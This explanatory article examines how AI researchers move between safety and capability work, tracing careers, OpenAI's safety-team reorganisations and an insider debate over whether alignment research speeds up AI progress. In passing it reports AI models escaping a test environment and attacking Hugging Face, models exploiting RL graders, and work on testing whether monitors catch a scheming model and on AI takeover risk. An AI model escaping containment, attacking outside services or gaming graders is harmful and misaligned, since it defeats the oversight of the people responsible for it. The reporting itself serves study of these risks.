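Mądry could use his evaluation skills in the new job. He co-authored SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, which measure performance on long technical tasks, and a team training models to reason needs such measurements too. OpenAI published both benchmarks in the months after his transfer and presented them partly as safety work. This gives some support to its statement that he would continue to work on safety, although much of the research may have been done before he moved. He was also a professor at MIT with a broad background in machine learning, so OpenAI could probably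 have placed him on many teams. His skills explain why reasoning research suited him, but not why he stopped leading Preparedness.

Madry then moved away from both alignment and capability research. He announced that he was leaving OpenAI for a new venture on the economic implications of AI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, which summarises a report by The Verge.

### From measuring AI to training it

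In 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments. Many people concerned about AI risk rely on Epoch AI's work, though it is not a safety team. It had built FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems whose answers software can check. Makers of RL environments also have to write tasks that are difficult for a model but easy to grade.

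The founders started this move themselves, without a lab having to recruit them. They said they wanted to enable the automation of all work, which they expected to make people much richer. Their beliefs about AI probably matter more than any pull from an employer. But labs had begun spending heavily on RL, and the prospect of selling to them would have attracted people with these skills whatever they believed about automation.

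### Two moves towards safety

Alex Irpan worked on robotics at Google for eight years before joining Google DeepMind's AI safety team in 2024. In a blog post about a month into the change, Irpan gives unusually detailed reasons for it, including some unrelated to safety. Irpan had become one of the most senior members of the robotics team, wanted a change, and wanted to see whether switching fields was possible. Irpan had already thought about moving three years before, and had enough of a safety net to cope if the move went badly.

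A colleague had argued against such moves, saying that research rewards specialisation and that robotics was specialised enough to give its experts an advantage over people in general machine learning. Irpan agreed that this was a reason to stay, but expected other areas of AI to run into problems that robotics researchers already knew well, so that some of the old expertise would carry over. Irpan planned to choose projects that used it while catching up on the rest.

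Irpan was especially keen on reinforcement learning (RL), which was becoming less useful in robotics. Most robotics researchers had turned to imitation learning, in which a robot copies demonstrations, because it was easier to debug and produced results sooner. Meanwhile, researchers were finding new uses for RL in language models. Irpan also expected software-only agents to work before general-purpose robots did. Changing fields therefore let Irpan make more use of a favourite skill than staying in robotics would have.

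Irpan writes in the post of enjoying the mathematics of AI safety in the early 2010s but doubting that any of it would matter. By 2024 there was plenty of experimental work, which "better fits my skill set". Irpan also considered research on fairness, but found that much of it dealt with classification, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan, and had too little to do with agents or RL. This is good first-hand evidence that a researcher can choose one worthy cause over another because its tasks are similar to their previous work.

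Beliefs about risk also influenced Irpan's move. Irpan put the chance of AI "wrecking everything" at around 2%, which seemed high enough to deserve attention, and doubted that existing ways of checking models would work on superhuman systems. Irpan had once thought that selling AI products for low-stakes uses would be best for alignment, because companies would learn from mistakes that did little harm. After ChatGPT put that idea into practice, Irpan was disappointed by how little safety research followed. Even so, in the post Irpan describes getting agents to choose good actions as simply an interesting problem, and warns that the move may not be permanent.

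John Schulman has worked on both capability and alignment research. He pioneered PPO, an RL algorithm that became a standard tool for RLHF, and co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. When Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team for controlling future superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024, The Verge reported that Schulman would take over Leike's responsibilities. Schulman left for Anthropic that August, saying he wanted to focus more on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He said he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI.

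He was therefore already responsible for alignment at OpenAI when he left to do more of it. His RL expertise was useful at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and wanting to do technical work himself could have been reason enough to leave a senior post. In February 2025, about six months after leaving OpenAI, he joined Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. His August statement is good evidence of why he chose Anthropic, but it gave little indication that he would leave so soon. Former colleagues and the chance to help build a new company are plausible reasons for the second move, and his skills would have suited almost any lab.

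### Comparing the careers

In the table, "Ngo" marks details that depend on his recollections. The last column gives possibilities, most of which would be hard to test.

| Career | Skill that carried over | Who started the move | Reason given | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph: safety to pretraining | Engineering and model training | Joseph chose Anthropic; its needs shaped the job | Shared values with the founders | Loyalty to colleagues; a wish to manage |
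| Perez's team: two weeks on pretraining research | Experiments on large models | Joseph asked for help | An urgent project had no staff | Familiarity with Anthropic's systems; belief in staying at the frontier |
| Hilton, Wu and Saunders: alignment to WebGPT | Preference training | Ngo: Schulman made the case for the project | Ngo: web access would make models more honest | Prestige; interest in the project |
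| Irving: OpenAI safety to Gopher and Sparrow | RLHF and knowledge of large language models | Irving, according to Mallaby and Ngo | Text contains human knowledge; Ngo: colleagues also gave safety reasons | Competition with OpenAI |
| Mądry: Preparedness to reasoning | Evaluation and general machine learning | OpenAI's leaders announced it | A bigger research role | Loss of a senior post; reorganisation |
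| Mechanize's founders: Epoch AI to RL environments | Designing tasks that software can grade | The founders | Automation would make people richer | Growing demand from labs |
| Irpan: robotics to safety | Reinforcement learning | Irpan | Interest in agents; concern about AI risk | Boredom; RL's decline in robotics |
| Schulman: OpenAI to Anthropic | Reinforcement learning | Schulman | More alignment and hands-on work | Tiredness with senior management |

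Everyone in the table had skills that the new job could use, but this doesn't show that such skills make people move. Someone without those skills would have been less likely to get the job, and less likely to become well known. The RL researcher who avoided WebGPT is the only person in these stories who had similar skills and didn't move.

Well-known cases can't give a rate of movement either, because nobody has counted the groups those researchers came from. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the company had once had about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that only about 16 remained. This is a rare estimate for a whole group, and it implies that nearly half had left, but it doesn't show where they went. The rate of movement into capability jobs would be about 7% of the original group if two of the 14 had taken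 them, and 33% if ten had. Knowing the careers of one or two of those who left would not show which figure is closer to the truth.

A list of famous cases is also a poor guide to whether more researchers move towards safety or away from it, since moves towards safety attract less attention. Irpan's reasons for moving are public only because Irpan keeps a blog. The balance also depends on the date of the count. Irving might have counted as a capability researcher while he was starting Gopher, and would count as a safety researcher at the UK institute. Schulman could count as moving towards safety in late 2024 and away from it a few months later.

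## What happens to staff when safety teams are reorganised

A reorganisation can be better evidence than a famous researcher's career because it affects everyone on a team, provided someone can find out where the staff went. OpenAI has reorganised its safety work at least six times since May 2024. The teams did very different work, so some cases are much more informative than others about technical skill.

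### Superalignment and the authors of one paper

OpenAI's Superalignment team studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. One of its projects, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), examined a weakness of RLHF. The method relies on people to judge a model's answers, but nobody may be able to judge a million lines of complicated code from a superhuman model. No such model existed, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

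They first fine-tuned the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained the large model on those flawed labels. Finally, they trained the large model on correct answers to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

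If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student it trained gets 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 60% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training loss to encourage confident predictions. Results were much poorer at predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, and the team concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale badly to superhuman models.

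"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" was meant as alignment research, but the daily work was fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned models whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, using 22 language datasets, chess puzzles and OpenAI's internal preference data. It wanted to draw out what a strong model already knows, which is also a goal of teams that train models to reason.

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, the same month its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike said on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to the newsletter Obsolete, which cites Fortune, the team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised it. Both complaints fit the explanations based on management decisions and access to computing power, and neither concerns how useful the researchers were elsewhere.

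Public sources partly show what eight of the paper's twelve authors did next. Jan Leike and Jan Kirchner worked on alignment at Anthropic, according to MATS's mentor profile *Jan Leike* and Foresight Institute's *Jan Kirchner*. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that Collin Burns joined Anthropic's technical staff in December 2024, but not what he worked on. For those who stayed at OpenAI, the best evidence is OpenAI's published list of contributors to its reasoning model o1.

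| Author | Next role | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-leads Alignment Science at Anthropic | Safety |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Alignment and model safety at Anthropic | Safety |
| Pavel Izmailov | Reasoning research at OpenAI, later at Anthropic | Capability |
| Yining Chen | Reasoning research on o1 | Capability |
| Bowen Baker | Reasoning research and internal red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) on o1 | Both |
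| Manas Joglekar | Reasoning research and safety research on o1 | Both |
| Collin Burns | Technical staff at Anthropic | Departed, type of work unclear |
| Ilya Sutskever | Left OpenAI in May 2024 | Departed, later work not classified |
| Leo Gao, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Wu | Not classified | Unknown |

Of the twelve authors, two worked in safety, two in capability research and two in both, while two departed and four are unknown. At least four (33%) did some capability work. If the two who departed and the four unknowns did too, the figure would be ten (83%). Profiles and later papers could probably settle some of those six cases, but for now the range is too wide to support a claim about what usually happened.

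The o1 credits are also undated. OpenAI lists Sutskever among the foundational contributors to o1's reasoning research, but he left months before the model came out, so his credit must be for earlier work. Izmailov, Chen, Baker and Joglekar may likewise have started on reasoning while Superalignment still existed. In that case, they moved or divided their time before management ended anyone's job.

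Izmailov's career is the best documented of the four. While at OpenAI, he wrote on his website that he worked on reasoning and had also worked on alignment. In his biography for a conference talk, *Keynote 6* (Izmailov, 2025), he added that he had since contributed to the reasoning and coding abilities of Anthropic's Claude 3.7. He is now also a professor at New York University. In a piece summarised in NYU Tandon's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he doubted that current training makes models' written reasoning faithful to how they reach their answers. Alignment researchers care a great deal about that question, so he seems to have stayed interested in their problems while doing capability work.

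Burns nearly moved again in 2026, when the US Commerce Department chose him to lead its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works on AI safety. The department replaced him with Chris Fall while he was still joining (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). He was evidently willing to take a safety post in government, whatever his work at Anthropic had been.

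OpenAI's o1 credits divide the people who worked on the model's safety into seven groups, and some of the same names appear in the list for reasoning research.

| Safety group | People | Also listed under reasoning research |
|---|---|---|
| Safety leads | 8 | 4 |
| Safety research | 14 | 4 |
| Preparedness evaluations | 17 | 3 |
| Internal red teaming | 4 | 3 |
| Safety leadership | 7 | 3 |
| External red teaming | 3 | 0 |
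| Safety infrastructure | 17 | 0 |

About a quarter of these people worked on both sides of the same model, and there is no sign that most of them had changed teams. Skill overlap could explain this, but infrastructure engineers should then be among the easiest to share, and none of them appears in the reasoning list. Seniority or interest in the research may matter more than engineering ability, or OpenAI may have credited infrastructure staff only once.

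Hunter Lightman and Vineet Kosaraju led the process supervision study that presented its results as good news for alignment, and both are among o1's foundational contributors. Their expertise in rewarding correct reasoning was directly relevant to o1. Here, research with an alignment purpose led to capability work, although this doesn't establish that either of them had belonged to a safety team.

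### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Two of the teams OpenAI broke up probably did much less technical work. Miles Brundage, its senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. He wrote that no leading lab was ready for AGI, and cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. Obsolete reported that OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team and absorbed it into other departments, but did not trace individual members.

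OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam. In early 2026 it disbanded the team and transferred all seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Platformer describes the team's purpose as promoting the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes a more technical description from OpenAI, about keeping systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values".

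If Platformer's description is closer to the truth, the seven transfers are poor evidence about technical skills, because people who explain a company's mission can be useful in many departments. There is also no evidence that any of the seven went to capability research. An OpenAI spokesperson said the staff would do similar work in their new roles, according to Çıtak (2026). A list of the seven people and their new teams would be better evidence than either description.

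Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist". By July 2026 he had told colleagues he was leaving, after nine years of safety research there. A February tally of the safety researchers OpenAI had retained could have counted him, but it would have been out of date by July.

### Preparedness and the merger with research

The Preparedness team did much more technical work. Its staff planned safeguards and built evaluations for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models acting autonomously. Capability teams also need people who can build evaluations.

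In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that preparedness work was now spread across several teams working on capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. A committee called the Safety Advisory Group governed this work, and its chair changed each year. The spokesperson said rotating the chair would balance continuity with fresh perspectives, but that hardly explains why the technical work needed to be spread out.

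Obsolete doesn't trace most of the people affected, but it reports that the team's head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, became an intern on a team working on healthcare applications of AI. He had been a manager since 2009, hadn't contributed code for 11 years, and said he was "back to building". He clearly moved from safety to product work, and his account suggests the move was voluntary. But shared skills don't explain the move well, since he presented himself as a beginner.

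OpenAI spread out the Preparedness team's work in 2025 but kept the function. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, where he had worked on AI safety, to lead Preparedness. Sam Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

A larger change followed in July 2026. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that all safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, already a vice-president of research and head of alignment. Her new title covered both research and safety. Chen wrote that the company was training models faster and releasing them more often, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before", according to Zeff, who saw the memo and reported on it for Wired. In a separate statement, Chen said safety staff should have an earlier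 and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after this merger. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), his work had covered alignment, rule-based rewards and preparedness evaluations. Stan counts the merger as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. Glaese and Jain had both already worked on reasoning research as well as safety, according to the o1 credits.

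The merger matters for reassignment mainly because one executive could now move people between safety and research without negotiating with another department. Changing whom a team reports to doesn't by itself change anyone's job, so a safety evaluator who did the same work for a different vice-president in August was not meaningfully reassigned.

Accounts conflict about what happened next to Preparedness. According to the Financial Times, it ceased to exist as a team in late July, soon after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said in an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain,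 but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI assigned areas such as biological risk and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams, but people disagree about whether these staff still form a team. OpenAI's *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, a job advertisement online in October 2026, says "Preparedness is hiring" and describes the team's work in the present tense. That supports the denial a little, although a company can keep a team's name after dividing up its work.

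OpenAI described disbanding its Preparedness team as streamlining ahead of a public share sale. Greg Brockman, its president, said the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. The Next Web found that nobody appeared to have lost a job, but it names only one person whose work changed, so the share of Preparedness staff who moved to capability research is unknown.

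### Scandinaro's new subject

Scandinaro stopped leading Preparedness at OpenAI after about five months and now works there on the implications of AI that improves itself. Based on the available description, his new role is still safety work. It isn't clear whether he asked for the change.

Research on the dangers of recursive self-improvement is close to capability research. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which can then help to build the next ones. OpenAI is pursuing this. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every human workday, as Fortune (2026) reported, and it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A capability team wants to know this ratio of agent to human work because it measures progress. Someone studying the dangers wants to know it for almost the same reason, because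 faster progress leaves less time to check each new model.

OpenAI's advertisement for safety researchers in this area lists tasks such as measuring how far AI has automated the work of technical staff, training models to misbehave so that researchers can study them, and testing whether monitors still catch a model that schemes. The post pays $380,000 to $500,000, and OpenAI wants "an exceptional technical executor" with good judgement about research. Apart from the subject, the same description would suit many capability jobs. Some of the tasks, such as designing ways to verify that companies comply with future safety agreements, are much less useful in capability work.

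A researcher in this job could end up doing capability work without being transferred again, for instance by building an evaluation that a training team then uses as a target. There is no evidence that Scandinaro has done so.

### The case for and against embedding safety staff

Supporters of merged teams argue that safety staff can do little from a separate department, where their warnings may not change what engineers do and the people who write risk assessments may not know the models well. The Next Web notes that many security organisations have moved specialists into engineering teams for this reason. A safety researcher who works alongside the people running reinforcement learning can object to a grader before a model learns to exploit it.

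OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack gives this argument some support, because doing that work well takes people who understand both the training runs and the dangers. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI is applying its alignment techniques at more stages of its RL runs, with reward models that detect unsafe behaviour and training that discourages models from exploiting graders. When monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

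After the merger, the company also paused RL on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. This is some evidence that embedded safety staff can sometimes slow work down. But the company hasn't said who made the decision, and a serious public incident could have forced a pause under almost any team structure.

Critics worry that safety staff will gradually take on the goals of the team around them. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, from the little-known newsletter AI Datum Point, stresses that Glaese reports to Chen, the head of research, so the person who settles conflicts over safety staff's time is also responsible for progress on new models. Shared skills make this risk worse. Before an important launch, a manager could ask an evaluator who builds graders for coding agents to spend a month improving the agents, but would gain little from borrowing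 a specialist in biological weapons. Embedding may therefore protect the safety work of such specialists while endangering that of staff whose skills are also useful for capability research.

Splitting risk work by subject can also leave nobody assessing a model's overall risk. A model that is acceptable on biology and cybersecurity separately might still be dangerous if it can act autonomously for days. A named team is also easier for regulators and staff to hold responsible. One former OpenAI employee told Obsolete in 2025 that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. This person may have been describing a period when OpenAI still had more separate safety teams, which would weaken the critics' case.

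The disagreement is mainly about who controls safety researchers' time and whether those researchers can stop a training run, and less about where they sit. A merged team with a protected headcount and the authority to halt training could do more for safety than a separate team whose reports nobody reads. OpenAI has published its 30-minute rule for security alerts, but no similar rule on how often managers may reassign safety staff.

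### A separate team at Anthropic

Anthropic has kept an Alignment Science team, which Leike co-leads and which still works on weak-to-strong generalisation. The company was advertising jobs on the team as recently as mid-2026, and says it has hired more than a third of its past safety fellows. This is reasonable evidence that the team has lasted and recruited, but it doesn't show how large the team is or whether it grew faster than the rest of the company.

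Researchers at Anthropic have the same transferable skills as those at OpenAI. OpenAI's paper "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" had twelve authors, at least four of whom later worked at Anthropic. Leike and Kirchner joined alignment there, while Izmailov worked on reasoning models. Anthropic also lent Ethan Perez's safety team to pretraining without closing the team, which shows that it can use its alignment researchers elsewhere when it wants to. Skill overlap alone therefore can't be enough to make a lab dissolve its safety teams.

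The comparison has limits. Former OpenAI safety staff founded Anthropic, so it may attract managers and researchers who would resist a merger of teams. Keeping a separate alignment team also doesn't guarantee that its researchers work only on alignment, since the company can have them spend time on production models.

### Did shared skills prompt the reorganisations?

If OpenAI had broken up safety teams to get capability researchers, it should have chosen the ones whose members were most useful for that work. Of the teams it closed within two years, Superalignment and Preparedness fit that prediction, but AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment don't, because their members seem to have had far less to offer a team that trains models.

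OpenAI also didn't cite a shortage of researchers. Chen wanted better coordination, Brockman wanted integration, and the company wanted to look leaner before selling shares. The omission is only weak evidence that a shortage played no part, since companies would be reluctant to announce that they were taking safety staff for products. The timing is more informative, because OpenAI dissolved Superalignment and AGI Readiness as their leaders left. This suggests that the teams had lost the people best able to defend them.

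Turnover among leaders continued in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the departures of Heidecke, Achiam, the ethics head Chloé Bakalar and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, alongside those of the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. The reorganisation affected staff with very different skills, so an explanation that applies only to people who can train models can't account for it.

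Skill overlap could still have made some decisions easier. Closing a team is less disruptive if the lab can give most of the staff useful work the next day, because it avoids redundancies and keeps people who know its systems. When managers were already close to closing a team, this might have persuaded them to do it. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because the managers would truthfully give their main reason and not mention how easily the staff could be reassigned.

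The July 2026 merger is the case where shared skills most likely had a stronger effect, though more because the teams' work overlapped than because their staff were interchangeable. Safety and research teams need to coordinate closely only when they work on the same training runs, graders and launches, and according to Chen's memo, faster releases had made that coordination harder. If OpenAI's safety staff had been theorists and policy experts, there would have been less reason to put them under a research executive.

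The o1 credits are good evidence that researchers with experimental skills were useful in both alignment and capability research. They can't show that those skills decided who moved, because all twelve weak-to-strong authors had worked on the same experimental project, which leaves no theorists to compare them with. A proper test needs the full membership of Superalignment in early 2024, a rating of each person's skills based on work published before then, and each person's main task a year later. OpenAI has the membership list and the later assignments, and former members could reconstruct much of both.

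## What researchers inside the labs say

Staff lists can show where researchers went, but people who have worked at the labs can describe what they believed they were doing and what pressures they felt. In August 2026, Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* drew long replies from people with experience at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, including Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team. The exchange is a good source on how insiders justify their choices, as long as readers allow for who was speaking and what they had to defend.

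### Who speaks and who stays silent

Most lab employees say nothing in public. In July 2026, some of them signed an open letter calling for the ability to control the pace of frontier AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi (2026) counted 1,095 signatures against 26,259 employees listed on LinkedIn, or about 4%. The rate was 1.9% at Google and DeepMind, which implies 5.6% for the other labs combined. The best-known researchers were much more likely to sign than their colleagues, so the letter is better evidence of what prominent staff think than of what typical staff think. Not signing is also poor evidence of disagreement, since people may fear for their jobs or dislike open letters.

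Public resignations are rarer still. Ngo complained that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to start pushing the frontier. Weeks later, *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon had quit Anthropic, alarmed by what he saw during three years there. A commenter on *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* pointed out that such coverage takes planning, because the person has to find an interested journalist and time the resignation to match the article. Recent news also helped the story get attention. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* linked it to that summer's announcements that OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken out of their test environments. A researcher who had quit quietly a year earlier for the same reasons would probably have gone unnoticed.

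Legal agreements and company training keep other views from becoming public. According to a comment on *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, some people had signed non-disparagement agreements with the company, so the lack of criticism from those who knew it best meant less than it seemed to. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who started in 2018, recalls training researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism, then turn the conversation to health or climate. Relaxing this guidance took months of internal lobbying. The former staff member still felt too bound by the training to say much about DeepMind's relations with other labs.

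Ngo and Marks both have something to gain from their positions. One commenter told Ngo that attacking the labs had earned him plenty of upvotes and respect, and Ngo agreed that his money and prestige from OpenAI should make people more sceptical of him. Marks chose to do the kind of work Ngo criticises. Their most credible statements are the ones that don't help their own case. Ngo, for example, said he deserved little credit for leaving OpenAI, because the main cause was the dissolution of Miles Brundage's team, after which he could have stayed only with much less research freedom. His departure is also a case of a researcher with mostly conceptual interests leaving the company after that reorganisation.

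### Ngo's argument about marginal impact

Ngo says he is confident that alignment researchers did much to speed up AI progress while their stated plan was to advance alignment faster than capabilities, though he isn't confident that the faster progress has been bad for the world. He blames the practice of justifying a project by its marginal impact, the difference between what happens with the project and what would have happened without it.

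Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and almost any project looks helpful in some of the alternative histories a researcher can imagine. Someone who already wants a job for its pay, prestige or excitement can choose one of those histories without noticing the bias. Ngo compares this person to an investor who knows the market is in a bubble but plans to sell just before it bursts. In both cases, success depends on predicting what many other people making the same calculation will do.

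He gives two examples of how this reasoning fails when a whole community uses it. People defended speeding up one input to AI progress by assuming that another input would limit progress. But safety-minded people found reasons to speed up the other inputs too, including investment, algorithms and the supply of skilled immigrants. People also argued that someone else would build a product if they didn't. But alignment-minded researchers worked on the early chatbots at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, so that "someone else" was often another alignment-minded researcher.

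Anthropic's first paper describes an attempt to train a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Its researchers argued that alignment research had been indirect because no broadly capable AI existed to study, and that language models had removed this excuse. Ngo replies that the team was creating a capable assistant to have something to align. These opposite descriptions are both accurate, so outsiders can learn little about the work from the label "alignment".

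Ngo expects the pattern to continue. He thinks the next big obstacle to more capable models may be tasks that software can't grade, and scalable oversight could provide training signals for them. A companion post, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, says one of the community's current mistakes is doing research that closely resembles capability research, especially trying to build automated alignment researchers. An AI that can plan and run alignment experiments could do the same for capability experiments.

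For this argument to hold, Ngo needs to show that the choices looked suspect when people made them, not only after ChatGPT. One commenter pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a severe critic of the labs, had praised an early paper that used RLHF to improve summaries. Yudkowsky liked that the researchers had measured how results broke down when a model optimised too hard for the reward. Ngo called this surprising and said it moved him slightly towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

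Other commenters said he had misunderstood the overhang argument. Its defenders accept that early progress brings dangerous AI sooner, but they hope that fewer chips will exist when it arrives, so that AI will then improve more slowly and people will have more time to study it. Faster software progress doesn't refute this, because software also improves more slowly with fewer chips. Another commenter replied that the dangerous period now seems likely to coincide with the fastest growth in hardware, which would make the timing terrible.

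### Marks's reply

When Marks read Ngo's account of Paul Christiano's decisions, he thought he would have made the same ones. He concedes that if those decisions made the world worse, he should change his own approach, and he won't claim that this time is different. He therefore thinks the deciding question is whether practical alignment research did more harm than good.

He first objects to Ngo's picture of good science. An alignment researcher will run into capability questions and shouldn't have to avoid them. Researchers also need to understand simple methods before they can judge complicated ones. Suppose a team trains a model through debate and the model's answers improve. Without an RLHF experiment for comparison, the team can't tell whether the debate helped or whether any training on human judgements would have done as well. Practical applications also expose ideas that sound deep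 but don't work.

Marks also thinks alignment progress will inevitably help companies sell AI, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. A project's commercial benefits therefore aren't enough to condemn it. He adds that AI companies still compete mainly on intelligence and secondarily on alignment.

Critics should also count the benefits. Marks argues that today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, that they write out much of their reasoning in language people can monitor, and that they are useful for work no software can grade, such as investigating an incident. He thinks all three could easily have gone worse. Ngo agrees that much has gone better than expected, but puts most of it down to luck.

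Marks's hope for the future depends on a chain of AI generations, each of which must not take over and must help people make the next one safe. To help, each generation has to be good at safety research and not sabotage it. Small improvements in each generation's odds greatly improve the odds for the whole chain. If each of 20 generations had a 98% chance of going well, the chance that all of them did would be 67%. At 99% each, it would be 82%. These percentages are invented, and Ngo objects that nobody can measure the real ones. A lab gets no reliable warning of how close it is to a takeover, so the plan can seem to be working even when a takeover is near.

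Ngo wants more people to investigate surprising behaviour for its own sake, and fewer to ask only whether a technique will work soon. He doesn't want to forbid any questions, and he praises several experimental researchers. He declined to give the full account of benefits and downsides that Marks wanted, because it would require judging what would have happened otherwise, and he distrusts such judgements. He would rather ask whether people reason in a way that their interests can easily distort.

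Marks compared his position to that of an engineer who improves weapons targeting to spare civilians, knowing that this also makes the army more effective. Ngo liked the analogy and extended it to a peace movement whose leaders take such jobs and which starts to count targeting research as peace work. He argued that the movement would no longer be able to tell members who are trying to prevent war from those who want to build weapons, and would lose the ability to act together.

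Marks is right that commercial usefulness alone doesn't prove that a project did harm. Ngo's suspicion of self-serving arguments is also reasonable, but it doesn't prove that a particular argument is wrong. No one can observe how AI would have developed without alignment research, so their main dispute may never be settled. They do agree that much alignment work inside labs also advances the product, which is more relevant to staffing.

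Marks said he publishes less than he used to, partly because of this overlap. Some of his work makes models more commercially valuable, and to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who care more about winning the commercial race or who worry about helping competitors. An alignment researcher can therefore lose some control over who benefits from their results even without changing teams.

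### The staffing point

Marks thinks labs can often move capability staff onto applied alignment, even staff who aren't mainly motivated by safety. A lab that wants a more honest or less hackable production model has plenty of engineers who can help and commercial reasons to assign them. Safety-minded researchers are therefore more likely to make a distinctive contribution through work the company wouldn't otherwise do.

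Marks still wants many safety researchers to spend time on production models. Otherwise they might miss mundane improvements, such as building RL environments that are harder to cheat. The work also teaches them how models generalise from training, which helps with longer-term research, and how to put a safety measure into a real system, so that they can do it quickly and properly when it matters. He concludes that people should choose according to their comparative advantage, meaning the work where they add most relative to others, and that staff who can do both should ideally rotate.

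His proposed rotation is between applied alignment and other safety research, with no period spent simply making models more capable. His view fits interviews in which MATS Research found that labs fill many safety implementation jobs with existing engineers. It also suggests that shared skills can protect safety research, if a lab's managers use capability staff for applied work and leave safety researchers free for other safety research.

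### How incentives change beliefs

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, replied to Ngo that researchers get almost no credit for avoiding capability work. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed giving language models space to think, the software that could turn them into agents, and why they would be weak at agent tasks. Its members saw these ideas as easy ways to advance capabilities, so they wrote nothing about them and returned to theory. The group then had trouble keeping people and raising money. Kulveit thinks that if it had pursued the ideas, it might have grown and its members might have become richer and better known.

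This is a rare example of work not done, but the only evidence for it is Kulveit's recollection. Other people developed similar ideas, so the group's silence may not have delayed anything. Its funding has improved since the start of 2026, and Kulveit says the group is now growing reasonably fast.

Kulveit's more important claim is that when people follow the incentives, their beliefs shift until the well-paid option seems harmless or even helpful. Few of them decide to endanger the world for money. Intelligence offers little protection, because clever people produce cleverer justifications. If Kulveit is right, researchers who are asked whether they moved for the money or because they changed their minds may give an honest but misleading answer, since the incentives could have caused the change of mind.

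Another researcher in the discussion said he could very likely earn ten times as much in a capability job, but didn't want to hasten his own death and everyone else's. Kulveit accepted that some people can resist such incentives, and guessed that he knew tens of them, but he doubted that most people could do so for long without psychological strain.

In an online discussion about why labs leave safety research unpublished, Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company "explicitly encourages safety work that also is useful for capabilities". He said his colleagues see the double benefit as a good thing and are generally confused when he says that safety work should preferably not advance capabilities. Others have since repeated this as a stronger claim, that OpenAI is heavily biased towards such work.

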